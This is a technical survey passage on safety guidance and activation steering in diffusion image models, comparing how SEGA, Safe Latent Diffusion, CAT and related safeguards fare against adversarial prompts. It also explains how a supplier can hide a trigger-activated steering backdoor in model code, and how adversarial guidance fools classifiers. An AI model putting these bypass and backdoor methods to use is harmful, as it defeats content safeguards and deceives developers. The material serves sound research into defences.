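CFG gives the sampler one direction to follow, from the null-text prediction towards the prompt's. Semantic guidance adds a direction for each concept that someone wants more or less of, such as glasses on a portrait or a particular painter's style. The best-known version, *SEGA* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023), needs no retraining or separate classifier. It changes only the prediction that the sampler receives, whereas activation steering changes values inside the denoiser. An operator can also use it as a safeguard by suppressing an unwanted concept, but it then has to work against prompts and states that favour that concept.

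### How SEGA builds its guidance term

At each step, the denoiser makes a third prediction, e_con, from the same state, with a short description of the concept as its text. The concept's direction is

d = e_con − e_null

with the sign reversed if the aim is to suppress the concept. SEGA turns this into a guidance term Γ and adds it to CFG:

Γ = g · m · d + a · ν

e = e_null + w (e_text − e_null) + Γ

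The concept scale g sets the strength of the edit. The mask m is 1 for the entries of d with the largest absolute values and 0 for the rest. The mask keeps an edit from altering the whole picture and several edits from interfering with each other. Brack and colleagues found that 1 to 5 per cent of the entries are enough for most edits, and about 10 per cent for a change of style. If the masks for two concepts each selected a random 5 per cent of the entries, only 0.25 per cent would fall under both, though masks for related concepts presumably overlap more.

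During a warm-up of several steps, the sampler leaves Γ out. This prevents a strong term from rearranging the composition before the picture has one. The momentum ν is a running average of earlier terms, starting at 0 and updated as

ν_next = β · ν + (1 − β) · Γ

Momentum in SEGA strengthens the change in entries that the concept has pushed in the same direction for several steps, and the factor a sets the strength of this effect. Momentum also builds up during the warm-up, so the edit starts with more force when the warm-up ends. With several concepts, SEGA computes a term for each and adds the weighted terms.

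*The Stable Artist* (Brack, Schramowski and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the method, selected the entries by comparing the concept's prediction with the prompt's prediction instead of the null-text prediction. Its best-known example starts from a portrait of a king, suppresses "male" and adds "female", producing a queen in a similar composition.

In Brack and colleagues' user study with 250 generated faces, SEGA added the wanted attribute in 95 per cent of cases and removed an existing one in 92 per cent. It was much less successful at removing whole objects from a scene, doing so in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for Composable Diffusion, a method that combines whole predictions without a mask, and 5 per cent for Prompt-to-Prompt. All the methods often reduced the object without eliminating it. Partial removal may be good enough for an artist, but a safeguard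 fails if it leaves a recognisable part of the object.

Brack and colleagues justify the formula with the same Bayesian argument used for CFG. That argument holds only for exact gradients, so they concede that "there are no guarantees" for SEGA's performance. They also found that a direction computed on one face could add glasses to other faces, but only when the images were generated from the same starting noise. The direction therefore depends on the intermediate state, so an attacker who alters that state changes the safeguard's guidance term as well as the image.

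### Safe Latent Diffusion

The use as a safeguard came first. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, describe the unwanted content in one text that lists 20 items, from hate to cruelty. They place the concept term inside the CFG bracket:

e = e_null + w (e_text − e_null − γ)

Apart from momentum, γ is μ · (e_unsafe − e_null), where e_unsafe is the prediction for the unwanted content. The factor μ differs from entry to entry. It is 0 unless e_text − e_unsafe lies below a threshold, and otherwise it grows with the gap between the two predictions up to a limit of 1. (The printed formula takes a maximum with 1, but the explanation of clipping only makes sense with a minimum.)

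To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected I2P (inappropriate image prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion. They generated ten images per prompt and counted the images that either of two classifiers flagged.

| Setting | Warm-up, out of about 50 steps | Flagged images |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 39% |
| Unwanted text as negative prompt | – | 18% |
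| Weak | 15 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 13% |
| Max | 0 | 9% |

The settings also differ in scale and threshold, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the classifiers' false positive rate is about the same as the 9 per cent flagged under Max, so many of those flagged images may be harmless. Brack and colleagues report that SEGA reduced the flagged share from 38 to 11 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 38 to 15 per cent on DeepFloyd-IF. But I2P contains ordinary users' prompts, which nobody optimised to defeat a safeguard, and only 1.5 per cent of them are toxic as text.

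The safety term is inactive during the warm-up, which takes up the first 14 per cent of a 50-step generation in the Strong setting. In the car experiment by Li and Chen, background, size and colour became fixed within about the first tenth of the generation. That experiment used a different model and sampler, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, someone who picks the starting noise or alters the first few states can influence much of the layout before the safety term takes effect.

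Momentum makes up for some of this. If the raw term were the same at every step, guidance in the Strong setting (a = 0.5, β = 0.7) would start after seven steps at 1.68 times the raw term and approach twice the raw term. The extra strength helps only if the unwanted content can still be removed by then. The Max setting has no warm-up, but Schramowski and colleagues note that it often behaves like a negative prompt, producing images that differ significantly from the originals.

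A negative prompt is in fact a special case of the same idea. Its formula from earlier rearranges to

e = e_null + w (e_text − e_null) − (w − 1)(e_neg − e_null)

which is CFG minus a concept direction at the fixed scale w − 1, with no mask, warm-up or momentum.

### When the prompt and the concept term conflict

A two-dimensional example shows how the terms compete. The first coordinate stands for "a house" and the second for "in the style of Van Gogh". An operator suppresses the style with a concept scale of 5, and the prompt has the usual guidance scale of 7.5. If the prompt and concept directions both have length 1 and we ignore the mask and momentum, the shift away from the null-text prediction is 7.5 times the prompt direction minus 5 times the concept direction.

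| Relation | Prompt direction | Concept direction | Resulting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (7.5, −5) |
| Partly aligned | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (6, −0.5) |
| Fully aligned | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2.5) |
| Opposed | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, −12.5) |

In the partly aligned case, the safeguard works as intended, removing the style while keeping the house. In the fully aligned case, the picture still moves towards Van Gogh because the concept scale of 5 is less than the prompt's guidance scale of 7.5. A concept scale of 7.5 would cancel the prompt, and the step would proceed as if on null text. In the orthogonal case, the house keeps its full strength, but the sampler pushes away from a style the prompt didn't request. In the opposed case, the prompt already excludes the style, so the safeguard adds an unnecessary push that could take the state outside the range of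 the training data.

The two terms balance when the concept scale equals w times the prompt's component along the concept, divided by the length of the concept direction. In the partly aligned case this is 7.5 × 0.6 / 1 = 4.5. If an attacker finds a wording that doubles the component to 1.2 without changing the rest, the balance point rises to 9, and the fixed scale of 5 leaves a shift of 4 towards the style. The attacker can also raise the balance point by altering the state to shorten the concept direction.

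In SEGA, the guidance scale multiplies only the prompt term, so when a user raises it, the operator has to adjust the concept scale to match. In Safe Latent Diffusion, the guidance scale multiplies both terms, so their balance stays the same. However, the limit of 1 on μ and the doubling from momentum restrict the safety term to about 2w times the concept direction. A prompt whose component along the unwanted content is more than twice as long as that direction would therefore outweigh the safety term in any of the four settings. This follows from the formula if the direction stays steady, but no experiment has checked it.

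*When Safety Collides* (2026) reports that the safety directions for different categories of harmful content can be incompatible or even opposed, so that adding them weakens the protection. In the example, suppressing (0, 1) and (0, −1) at equal scales has no effect because the two terms cancel. The paper's method measures at each step which category's direction best matches the prompt's and applies only that one. Only one safety term at a time would then act against a prompt that combines two unwanted things.

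### Why a fixed negative direction disturbs harmless images

CFG pushes hardest when the state is far from what the prompt describes, which is useful for attraction. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, point out that reversing the sign keeps this property, so a fixed negative direction is strongest where the unwanted concept is absent and weakest where it is present. They start instead from the distribution that an operator wants, which is the model's own distribution multiplied by the probability that the concept is absent:

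p(z) · (1 − p(c | z))

The gradient of the logarithm of the second factor is

−[p(c | z) / (1 − p(c | z))] · ∇log p(c | z)

The concept direction approximates the gradient on the right, so the correct scale is the odds that the state belongs to the unwanted concept. Dynamic negative guidance uses these odds, multiplied by a constant, as the scale at each step.

The one-dimensional example from the previous section, where +1 is a cat and −1 is a car, shows the difference. In this version, the noise variance is 1, there is no positive prompt, and the guidance suppresses "car", whose own clean estimate is always −1.

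| State | Estimate without text | Odds of a car | Fixed scale 1 | Fixed scale 7.5 | Dynamic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 2.52 | 13.97 | 1.00 |
| −1 | −0.76 | 7.39 | −0.52 | 1.03 | 1.00 |

At a fixed scale of 1, the car state's estimate is still negative, and the harmless cat state's estimate is already well outside the data. Raising the scale to 7.5 corrects the car's estimate but moves the cat's to 14. With exact odds, the dynamic scale gives the right answer in both rows.

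Even this method has more difficulty correcting late changes to the state. With the state at −1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the odds of a car are about 2,981, and the correction needs odds that large because the concept direction has shrunk to 0.0007. Practical versions cap the estimated probability for numerical stability. A cap of 0.99 would limit the odds to 99 and leave the estimate at −0.93, which is still a car. The method also gives little protection in the early steps, because the estimated probability starts at a low prior value and rises only when the concept begins to appear.

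Koulischer and colleagues estimate the probability with the running tally that Feedback Guidance later used, so their method also misses changes made to the state between updates.

On CIFAR-10, when few unwanted images remained, dynamic negative guidance removed a chosen class with less damage to image quality and to the balance of the other classes than a fixed direction or Safe Latent Diffusion. A small test on Stable Diffusion 2 used five prompts that imply an object without naming it. For an English breakfast prompt, both the fixed and dynamic methods could remove the egg. When the negative text was an unrelated city skyline, the fixed method still changed the picture, including a teacup, while the dynamic method barely altered it. Koulischer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't verify the removals with an object classifier.

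Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, doubt that the odds work well for free text. "Everything except Van Gogh" is not a coherent class, so the estimated probability tends to stay at a middling value, and the odds magnify any error when it approaches 1. Their own score compares squared distances between predictions:

‖e_text − e_null‖² − ‖e_text − e_con‖²

The score is high when the prompt's prediction is far from the null-text prediction and close to the concept's. With the null-text prediction at the origin, the four cases in the house example score −1 (orthogonal), 0.2 (partly aligned), 1 (fully aligned) and −3 (opposed). Concept Removal Guidance adds the scores from earlier steps and an estimate for the finished image. It changes the prediction only when the total exceeds a threshold, subtracting enough of the concept direction to bring the total down to the threshold,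 usually with an extra multiplier for safety. With a threshold of 0 and only the current score, it would change only the two aligned cases.

Choi and colleagues compared how well the methods removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Thirty people chose among five artists for each picture, so random guessing would pick each artist about 20 per cent of the time.

| Method | Van Gogh still recognised | Other artists recognised |
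|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| Fixed negative direction | 37.6% | 81.6% |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 30.4% | 72.4% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 25.9% | 82.0% |

In the human evaluation, the fixed direction did not appear to make other styles harder to recognise. When GPT-4o judged the pictures, recognition of the other artists fell from 90 to 74 per cent with the fixed direction, so the size of the side effect depends on the judge. Dynamic negative guidance did worst on the other artists in both evaluations, despite its design. This is consistent with the objection about free text, but one style and one model are too little evidence to confirm it.

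### Results under adversarial prompts

Researchers have tested these safeguards mainly against optimised prompts, which strengthen the pull towards the unwanted concept without directly modifying the intermediate states. Choi and colleagues used published collections of such prompts, all aimed at nudity, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts whose output a detector flags as showing the target. The last column gives the FID between each method's images for 1,000 ordinary captions and the unprotected model's, so a lower value means the method changes ordinary images less.

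| Safeguard | ASR, P4D | ASR, UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR, MMA-Diffusion | FID, ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 62.6 |
| Fixed negative direction | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 51.7 |
| Dynamic negative guidance | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 56.0 |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 36.1 |

Safe Latent Diffusion thus gave little protection, even in the setting that left only 9 per cent of images flagged on I2P. On P4D, its Medium and Strong settings had ASRs of 90.7 and 91.4 per cent, higher than with no safeguard. The limited size of its safety term may be one reason, but Choi and colleagues didn't test for the cause. Concept Removal Guidance had the lowest ASR in two of these three collections and disturbed ordinary images least.

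*DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) found Safe Latent Diffusion somewhat more effective. Its Max setting reduced the average ASR across four attacks from 67.1 to 40.7 per cent. The absolute rates are not comparable with those in the other study, because the 451 P4D prompts used in *DiSCO* had an ASR of only 34.1 per cent on the unprotected model, against 85.4 per cent in the other study. Under Ring-A-Bell, an attack that builds prompts from a general representation of the concept, the ASR was still 72.6 per cent with Safe Latent Diffusion, compared with 23.2 per cent for ESD and 3.2 per cent for RECE, two methods that change the weights.

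Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to guidance defining unsafe content through text, which concept-level attacks can get around. Safe denoisers avoid this dependence by steering away from example images. But the results of Choi and colleagues suggest that the fixed rule for setting guidance strength also contributes, because Concept Removal Guidance takes its direction from text too, yet allowed only 2.1 per cent on their longest Ring-A-Bell prompts. In the same study, RECE allowed 69.5 per cent on MMA-Diffusion.

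The sampler also affects these rates. When Choi and colleagues replaced DDPM with the deterministic DPM-Solver++, ASR on MMA-Diffusion rose from 45.3 to 59.8 per cent for the fixed direction and fell from 16.4 to 9.9 per cent for Concept Removal Guidance. On Stable Diffusion 3, a flow-matching model, Concept Removal Guidance reduced ASR on P4D from 67.5 to 6.0 per cent, and the fixed direction reduced it to 13.9 per cent. Choi and colleagues caution that prompts adapted to their method may still get past it. The published prompt collections predate the method, so results on them don't measure how well it resists an attacker who optimises against its score.

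## Can the network's internal activations be steered regardless of the prompt?

Activation steering changes the values that one layer of the network passes to the next, before the network makes the predictions that SEGA recombines. It requires control of the running model but no particular prompt wording. The first experiments used models that take no prompt, so they show that changing activations can control what an image contains, but not that it can override a prompt.

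### The bottleneck of a U-Net

Many diffusion models, including the early versions of Stable Diffusion, use a U-Net as the denoiser. Its first half shrinks the noisy input in stages to a coarse grid, and its second half expands the grid back to full size. Skip connections carry detail directly from the first half to the second. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) used the name h-space for the activations at the bottleneck, the coarsest point. They found that adding an array of numbers, Δh, to these activations during generation changed the picture's meaning in a consistent way.

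A Δh that made one face smile also made other faces smile. Multiplying it by a larger number strengthened the smile, and a negative multiple, which the training had not covered, moved the expression the other way. Adding the arrays for several attributes produced all of those attributes together. A single array, averaged over 20 faces and over the edited steps, worked almost as well as arrays computed for each face and step. Random arrays of the same size changed the picture little and left it realistic, while comparable random changes to the noise prediction distorted it severely.

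Kwon and colleagues tested this on models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits. Eighty people compared the edits with those of DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole model for each edit. They preferred the h-space edits in 95 per cent of comparisons for ordinary facial attributes and 77 per cent for churches, but only 63 per cent for changes outside the training data, such as a face in the style of Modigliani. The method rarely changed the overall style or the surrounding objects.

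*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas et al., 2023) swapped the bottleneck activations, known as h-space, between two generations at every step while keeping the noise fixed. This exchanged high-level features such as gender but left the backgrounds in place, presumably because the skip connections bypass the bottleneck. Someone who controls h-space therefore controls much of a picture's subject, but not the whole picture.

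Kwon and colleagues left text-guided models such as Stable Diffusion to later work. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) has since used h-space in a latent diffusion model to guide artistic style. It reports that the activations for different artists form clusters that stay separate as noise increases.

### Why Asyrp changes only half of the step

Kwon and colleagues call their procedure Asyrp, short for asymmetric reverse process. A DDIM step uses the noise prediction e twice, first to estimate the clean latent and then to add noise back. Asyrp uses the steered prediction to estimate the clean latent and the original prediction to add noise back.

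If the steered prediction enters both terms, they nearly cancel. The clean estimate and the predicted noise always add up to the current state, so whatever steering adds to the image, it takes away from the noise. The next state mixes the two in almost the same proportions and comes out almost the same. In the running example, with z_t = 1 and ᾱ_t = 0.36, suppose steering lowers e from 0.5 to 0.4. The clean estimate rises from 1 to 1.13. With a step of realistic size, to ᾱ_s = 0.37, the results are:

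| Where the steered prediction enters | Next state | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither term | 1.005 | – |
| Both terms | 1.007 | 0.002 |
| Clean estimate only | 1.086 | 0.081 |

The one-sided change moves the state 47 times as far, because it adds to the image without taking anything from the noise.

Changing both terms can edit an image, although Kwon and colleagues conclude that it cannot. Their proof that the two changes cancel covers only a single step, and small changes can add up over a trajectory. CFG, for example, changes both terms at every step and clearly alters the result. Haas and colleagues also found that h-space edits work when the steered prediction enters both terms, and that Asyrp only amplifies them. Their version runs the network once per step, while Asyrp runs it twice.

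The timing of the steering also matters. Asyrp steers from the start of sampling until the estimate of the clean image shows nearly all of its visual attributes. It then lets ordinary denoising continue and adds fresh noise near the end to improve quality. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) still describes the same three stages. Steering early is consistent with Li and Chen's finding that coarse features become fixed early in sampling.

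Changing activations is also closely related to changing the intermediate state. In *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) used the denoiser's features to find directions in which the state can move, and edited images by moving it in those directions at particular timesteps. An attacker who can write to the state but not to the activations may therefore achieve some of the same edits.

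### Three ways to find a direction

The simplest method takes two sets of examples, such as faces with and without glasses, and subtracts the second set's average activation from the first's. It needs no training. The resulting direction includes everything that differs on average between the sets, so if the people with glasses are older, adding the direction also ages the face. Haas and colleagues used a classifier to label generated faces and removed such overlaps by projection. For example, if the glasses direction is (1, 0.5) and the age direction is (0, 1), removing the overlap leaves (1, 0). Projection only removes side effects that someone has thought to look for.

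Directions can also be learned. Kwon and colleagues trained a small network to produce Δh, using CLIP to compare the change in the image with the difference between two descriptions, such as "face" and "smiling face". Training used 1,000 samples and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. A second term in the objective penalised changes to the clean estimate, which helps keep the rest of the picture intact.

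Haas and colleagues also found directions without using labels or descriptions. The main axes of variation in h-space corresponded to pose, smile, gender and age, but someone had to look at the images to see what each one changed.

A sparse autoencoder, which can also serve to audit a model, splits an activation into many features of which only a few are active at once. An encoder turns the activation a into a list of features f, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation â. Training minimises

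‖a − â‖² + λ · ‖f‖₁

where the second term, the sum of the features' absolute values, pushes most of them to 0. An operator can then weaken the features linked to one concept and leave the others alone.

In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied activation steering to FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. These models use a transformer as the denoiser, which has no U-Net bottleneck, so researchers have to choose where to steer. Their method, SafeDIG, first ranks possible locations, then trains on the differences between activations for paired safe and harmful prompts. On the I2P prompts, it reduced the share of flagged images from 24.7 to 11.5 per cent on FLUX.1 Dev and from 45.7 to 25.7 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

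SAeUron, an earlier sparse-autoencoder method that Xue and colleagues adapted to the same models, was much less effective. On FLUX.1 Dev, it lowered the share of flagged images to 21.0 per cent, but the share of prompts that produced at least one flagged image in ten attempts rose from 54.0 to 57.3 per cent.

Sparse features do not make steering selective by themselves. One of SafeDIG's two operations reconstructs the harmful part of an activation, â_harm, and moves the activation away from it:

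a′ = a − γ · (â_harm − a)

If no harmful feature is active and the decoder returns 0, the formula still gives (1 + γ) · a, so it enlarges a harmless activation. Xue and colleagues limit the size of the change to protect image quality.

| Method | What it needs | How selective it is |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Two sets of examples | Moves everything that differs on average between the sets |
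| Learned direction or map | Training, with descriptions or paired examples | Depends on the objective, which can penalise unwanted changes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many stored activations, training and a choice of features | Can target a few features, if the concept has features of its own |

### Conditioned Activation Transport

As a safeguard, a fixed steering vector has an obvious weakness: the model adds it to every activation, harmful or not. Suppose harmful activations lie around 4 on some axis and harmless ones around 0. A vector of −4 moves the harmful ones to 0 but pushes the harmless ones to −4, where the later layers may never have operated. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) developed Conditioned Activation Transport (CAT) to avoid this. It changes an activation z by

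z′ = z + α · C(z̄) · (T(z̄) − z̄)

Here z̄ is the average activation over all tokens, T is a learned map from harmful to safe activations, α is the strength, and C is a gate that is 1 when z̄ looks harmful and 0 otherwise. When C is 0, the layer's output is unchanged. All tokens receive the same shift.

The map is a small neural network. Its training minimises

‖z_safe − T(z_harmful)‖ + λ · ‖z_safe − T(z_safe)‖

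The second term trains the map to leave safe activations unchanged, so the map can learn which activations to change. In the example above, it should send both 4 and 0 to 0.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested three kinds of gate: a box around the known harmful activations, a flat boundary between harmful and safe activations, and an ellipsoid around the harmful ones. For training data, they had a language model write 2,300 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair describe nearly the same scene, but only one includes a harmful detail.

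They also use artificial two-dimensional data to explain why a learned map might do better than a simple one. In one case, the harmful points form a horizontal oval and the safe points form a vertical oval with the same centre. The difference between their means is 0, so steering with that difference as a fixed vector does nothing. A linear map that rescales each axis separately squeezes the points into a thin strip, while the learned map reproduces the vertical oval.

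The tests on real models used Z-Image, a latent diffusion model with a transformer denoiser, and Infinity, an autoregressive model that predicts an image at successively finer resolutions instead of denoising it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues steered only the second half of the layers in both the text and image components, because steering early layers destroyed the images. The classifier ShieldGemma 2 assessed the images generated from harmful prompts, and the CLIP score (higher is better) measured how well the models still followed harmless captions.

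| Model | Steering | Gate | ASR | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | None | – | 33.9% | 0.35 |
| Z-Image | Fixed vector | None | 10.9% | 0.34 |
| Z-Image | Per-axis linear map | None | 1.7% | 0.08 |
| Z-Image | Per-axis linear map | Box | 2.6% | 0.22 |
| Z-Image | CAT's learned map | None | 7.0% | 0.33 |
| Z-Image | CAT's learned map | Box | 9.6% | 0.23 |
| Infinity | None | – | 31.7% | 0.33 |
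| Infinity | Fixed vector | None | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Infinity | Per-axis linear map | None | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| Infinity | Per-axis linear map | Ellipsoid | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| Infinity | CAT's learned map | None | 2.2% | 0.18 |
| Infinity | CAT's learned map | Box | 4.8% | 0.32 |

Each row of the table shows the best strength for that combination. The learned maps include the second training term. The linear map's near-zero ASR is not evidence that it works, since a model that outputs noise also produces no harmful images.

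The numbers support the argument against fixed vectors less well than the explanation does. On harmless captions, the fixed vector lowered the CLIP score by only 0.01 on each model. Its main fault in these tests was leaving more harmful content in place. But the CLIP score is a coarse measure and could miss changes in detail or style that a user would notice.

Gating helped on Infinity, where the box gate raised the learned map's CLIP score from 0.18 to 0.32 but reduced safety modestly. On Z-Image the best result used no gate, and adding the box gate made both measures worse. This is surprising, because a gate can only switch steering off. Perhaps the box gate allowed steering in some layers but not others, which left the activations inconsistent. With the ellipsoid gate, Z-Image's ASR was 34.8 per cent for every kind of steering, about the same as without steering, so the gate probably almost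 never opened.

Training uses 90 per cent of the pairs, which leaves about 230 harmful prompts for testing, so the gap between the fixed vector and CAT on Z-Image is nine images, 25 against 16. CAT is clearly better than no steering, but its lead over the fixed vector on that model is uncertain. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that prompts adapted to the method may get past it, that averaging over tokens can miss harmful content in one part of the picture, and that they relied on an automated judge.

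In another experiment, they steered the text encoder and the image component separately, which bears directly on whether steering can work independently of the text.

| Steered component | ASR, Z-Image | ASR, Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 31.7% |
| Text only | 2.2% | 30.4% |
| Image only | 35.7% | 33.0% |
| Both | 7.0% | 4.8% |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that safety requires steering both the text encoder and the image generator. That holds for Infinity, but not for Z-Image, the only diffusion model in the study. On Z-Image, steering the text encoder alone was safer than steering both, and steering the denoiser alone had no visible benefit. CAT worked there by changing the text representation that the denoiser received.

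Steering inside a denoiser may still work against a prompt in some cases. Xue and colleagues report that the denoiser's blocks where text and image tokens first mix often give the best balance between safety on new categories and on old ones. But those blocks still process the text, so this is some way from steering the picture independently of the prompt.

### A hidden steering step in the model's code

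A malicious supplier can build the same operation into a model before distributing it. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which the supplier changes the code that defines the model. The supplier does not retrain the model and needs no access to the victim's data, prompts or servers. The added step does nothing until a chosen trigger appears in the prompt, so the victim, a developer who downloads the model, finds nothing wrong when running the usual benchmarks. When the trigger appears, the step shifts an internal representation towards the supplier's goal.

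In the image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1, the hidden step acted on the text encoders. The denoiser's code was unchanged and worked normally, but from a description that was no longer the user's. Briglia and colleagues generated images from ordinary captions and used a vision-language model to check them for nudity, one of two planted concepts. With the trigger, the share of images classified as containing nudity rose from below 1 per cent in all three models to 19.3 per cent in Stable Diffusion 2.1, 46.9 per cent in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 90.5 per cent in FLUX-1. Briglia and colleagues suggest that the additional text encoder in the two newer models amplifies the effect, but these models also differ in many other ways.

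The study also covered LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, which answer questions about pictures, and BLIP, which retrieves pictures that match a text. In one test, the hidden step made the question-answering models identify other companies' cars as BMWs.

Fourteen machine learning practitioners then reviewed clean and tampered versions of the definition files for Qwen3-VL and BLIP. Before any warning, eight preferred the tampered Qwen3-VL file, ten preferred the tampered BLIP file, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning that a backdoor might be present, one reviewer found it in Qwen3-VL and nobody found it in BLIP. The study was small and did not include an image generator's code. But the reviewers had an easier task than a real developer would, because they received only the relevant files instead of a whole repository.

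Checking weights and running benchmarks is therefore not enough. Loading some models from public repositories runs code that the supplier wrote, so developers also have to treat the definition file as a program. If a trusted copy of that code exists, an automatic comparison with it should reveal an added step more reliably than reading the code.

Briglia and colleagues tested a different check that looks for unusual changes in activations between consecutive layers. It caught 92.4 per cent of the steered inputs on BLIP, with 9.9 per cent false alarms, and all 500 on Qwen3-VL, with 2.6 per cent false alarms. They did not report testing it on the image generators, and they warn that an attacker could make the change harder to detect by spreading it over several layers.

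### Does steering override CFG or work through it?

CFG runs the denoiser twice, so the answer depends on which run the steering affects. Suppose it changes the prediction with the prompt by Δ_text and the null-text prediction by Δ_null. The guided prediction then changes by

w · Δ_text + (1 − w) · Δ_null

In the running example, with e_null = 0.2, e_text = 0.5 and w = 7.5, the guided prediction without steering is 2.45.

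| Effect of steering on the two predictions | Guided prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Raises both by 0.1 | 2.55 | +0.10 |
| Raises only e_text by 0.1 | 3.20 | +0.75 |
| Raises only e_null by 0.1 | 1.80 | −0.65 |
| Raises e_text by 0.12 and e_null by 0.10 | 2.70 | +0.25 |

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) amplifies the difference between the prediction made with the prompt, e_text, and the one made without it, e_null. An equal change to both predictions leaves this difference the same, so the change keeps its original size while CFG amplifies the prompt's influence. CFG also amplifies a change made only to e_text. A change made only to e_null has the opposite effect, so a safeguard that tries to suppress a concept this way could strengthen it.

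The last row is probably the most realistic case for steering inside the denoiser. Even if someone adds the same Δh in both runs, the later layers combine it with different texts, so the two predictions may change by different amounts. In this row, the changes differ by only 0.02, but that more than doubles the effect. The steered step also produces a different next state, which alters both predictions again.

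These effects are derived from the formula, not measured. Kwon and colleagues did not use CFG because their models took no prompt. In the backdoored image generators that run CFG with null text, the trigger appears only in the user's prompt, so the hidden step should change only e_text, and CFG should amplify the change. The tests of CAT compare components of the model but not CFG's two predictions.

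An experiment could settle the question by steering the prompted run and the null-text run separately, from the same starting noise and at several guidance scales. At a guidance scale of w = 1, the null-text prediction drops out of the guidance formula, so steering only the null-text run should have no effect, while steering the prompted run should still change the image.

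## How do adversarial guidance terms work alongside the prompt to fool image classifiers?

Semantic guidance and activation steering change what a picture shows, whereas an adversarial guidance term is meant to make a separate image classifier mislabel a picture that still matches the prompt. For instance, people should see a cat while the classifier answers "dog". *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) defines success as a disagreement between the classifier and an ideal human judge. Ordinary photographs can cause such errors too, such as when a classifier that relies on water to recognise sharks fails on a shark lying on sand.

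The attacker runs the diffusion model and so controls every state, but access to the classifier varies. An attacker who has the classifier's weights can compute its gradients. Otherwise, the attacker can take gradients from another classifier (the surrogate) and hope that images that fool it also fool the intended one (the victim), or can query the victim and read its output probabilities.

### How the classifier's gradient joins the prediction

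AdvDiff, which Dai, Liang and Xiao published in 2024, adds one term to CFG. In the notation used here, its prediction is

e = e_null + w (e_text − e_null) − s · σ · ∇log p(ỹ | z_t)

where ỹ is the wrong label, s is the adversarial scale and σ = √(1 − ᾱ_t) is the noise level. The argument is the one behind CFG with another factor: the sampler now favours states with a high value of p(z) · p(c | z)^w · p(ỹ | z)^s. This product assumes that the prompt's class and the wrong label are independent once the state is known. With a perfect classifier that assumption would fail badly, because a clear picture of a cat is not a dog, and the two terms would compete over the content. The attack needs pictures on which people and the classifier disagree.

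In the running example, with z_t = 1, ᾱ_t = 0.36 and a guided prediction of 2.45, suppose the gradient is 0.5 and s = 1. The new term lowers the prediction by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, to 2.05, and the next state rises from 0.19 to 0.38.

A conventional attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a finished image and searches for a change, within a fixed size limit, that makes the wrong label more likely. Nothing processes the image afterwards. A guidance term acts during generation, so the denoiser responds to each change at the following steps and may remove it or develop it into part of the scene. No fixed limit applies to the final difference, but in practice guidance can still produce little more than a small perturbation, much like a conventional attack. Collins and colleagues show an image generated with AdvDiff's kind of guidance that barely differs from the one generated without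 it.

### Why ordinary classifiers give poor directions

An off-the-shelf classifier is trained on clean photographs, so its gradient on a noisy state is a poor guide to what would change its prediction on the finished image. Collins and colleagues therefore decode the clean estimate ẑ_0 into an image, feed that to the classifier, and backpropagate the gradient through the decoder and the denoiser to z_t. They also leave the classifier term out of the noisiest steps, which makes sense because early clean estimates are still rough.

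Huang and Tang (2025) are less consistent in *ScoreAdv*. For face recognition, they use the clean estimate because the recognition model learned from clean images. For ImageNet classifiers, they take the gradient on the noisy state, even though the same reasoning applies.

The clean estimate solves only part of the problem, because even on a clean photograph, an ordinary classifier's gradient tends to point towards a change that nobody can see. Classifier guidance originally used a classifier trained on noisy images, and this training also made the classifier harder to fool with tiny changes. To get a similar effect from an ordinary classifier, Collins and colleagues average its outputs over several transformed copies of the clean estimate. Averaging favours visible features because they usually survive cropping or rotation, while finely tuned pixel patterns often stop working.

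This was still not enough to produce the natural-looking errors they wanted, so NatADiff also changes the text guidance:

e = e_null + (1 − μ) · w · v_c + μ · ρ · v_both − s · σ · g

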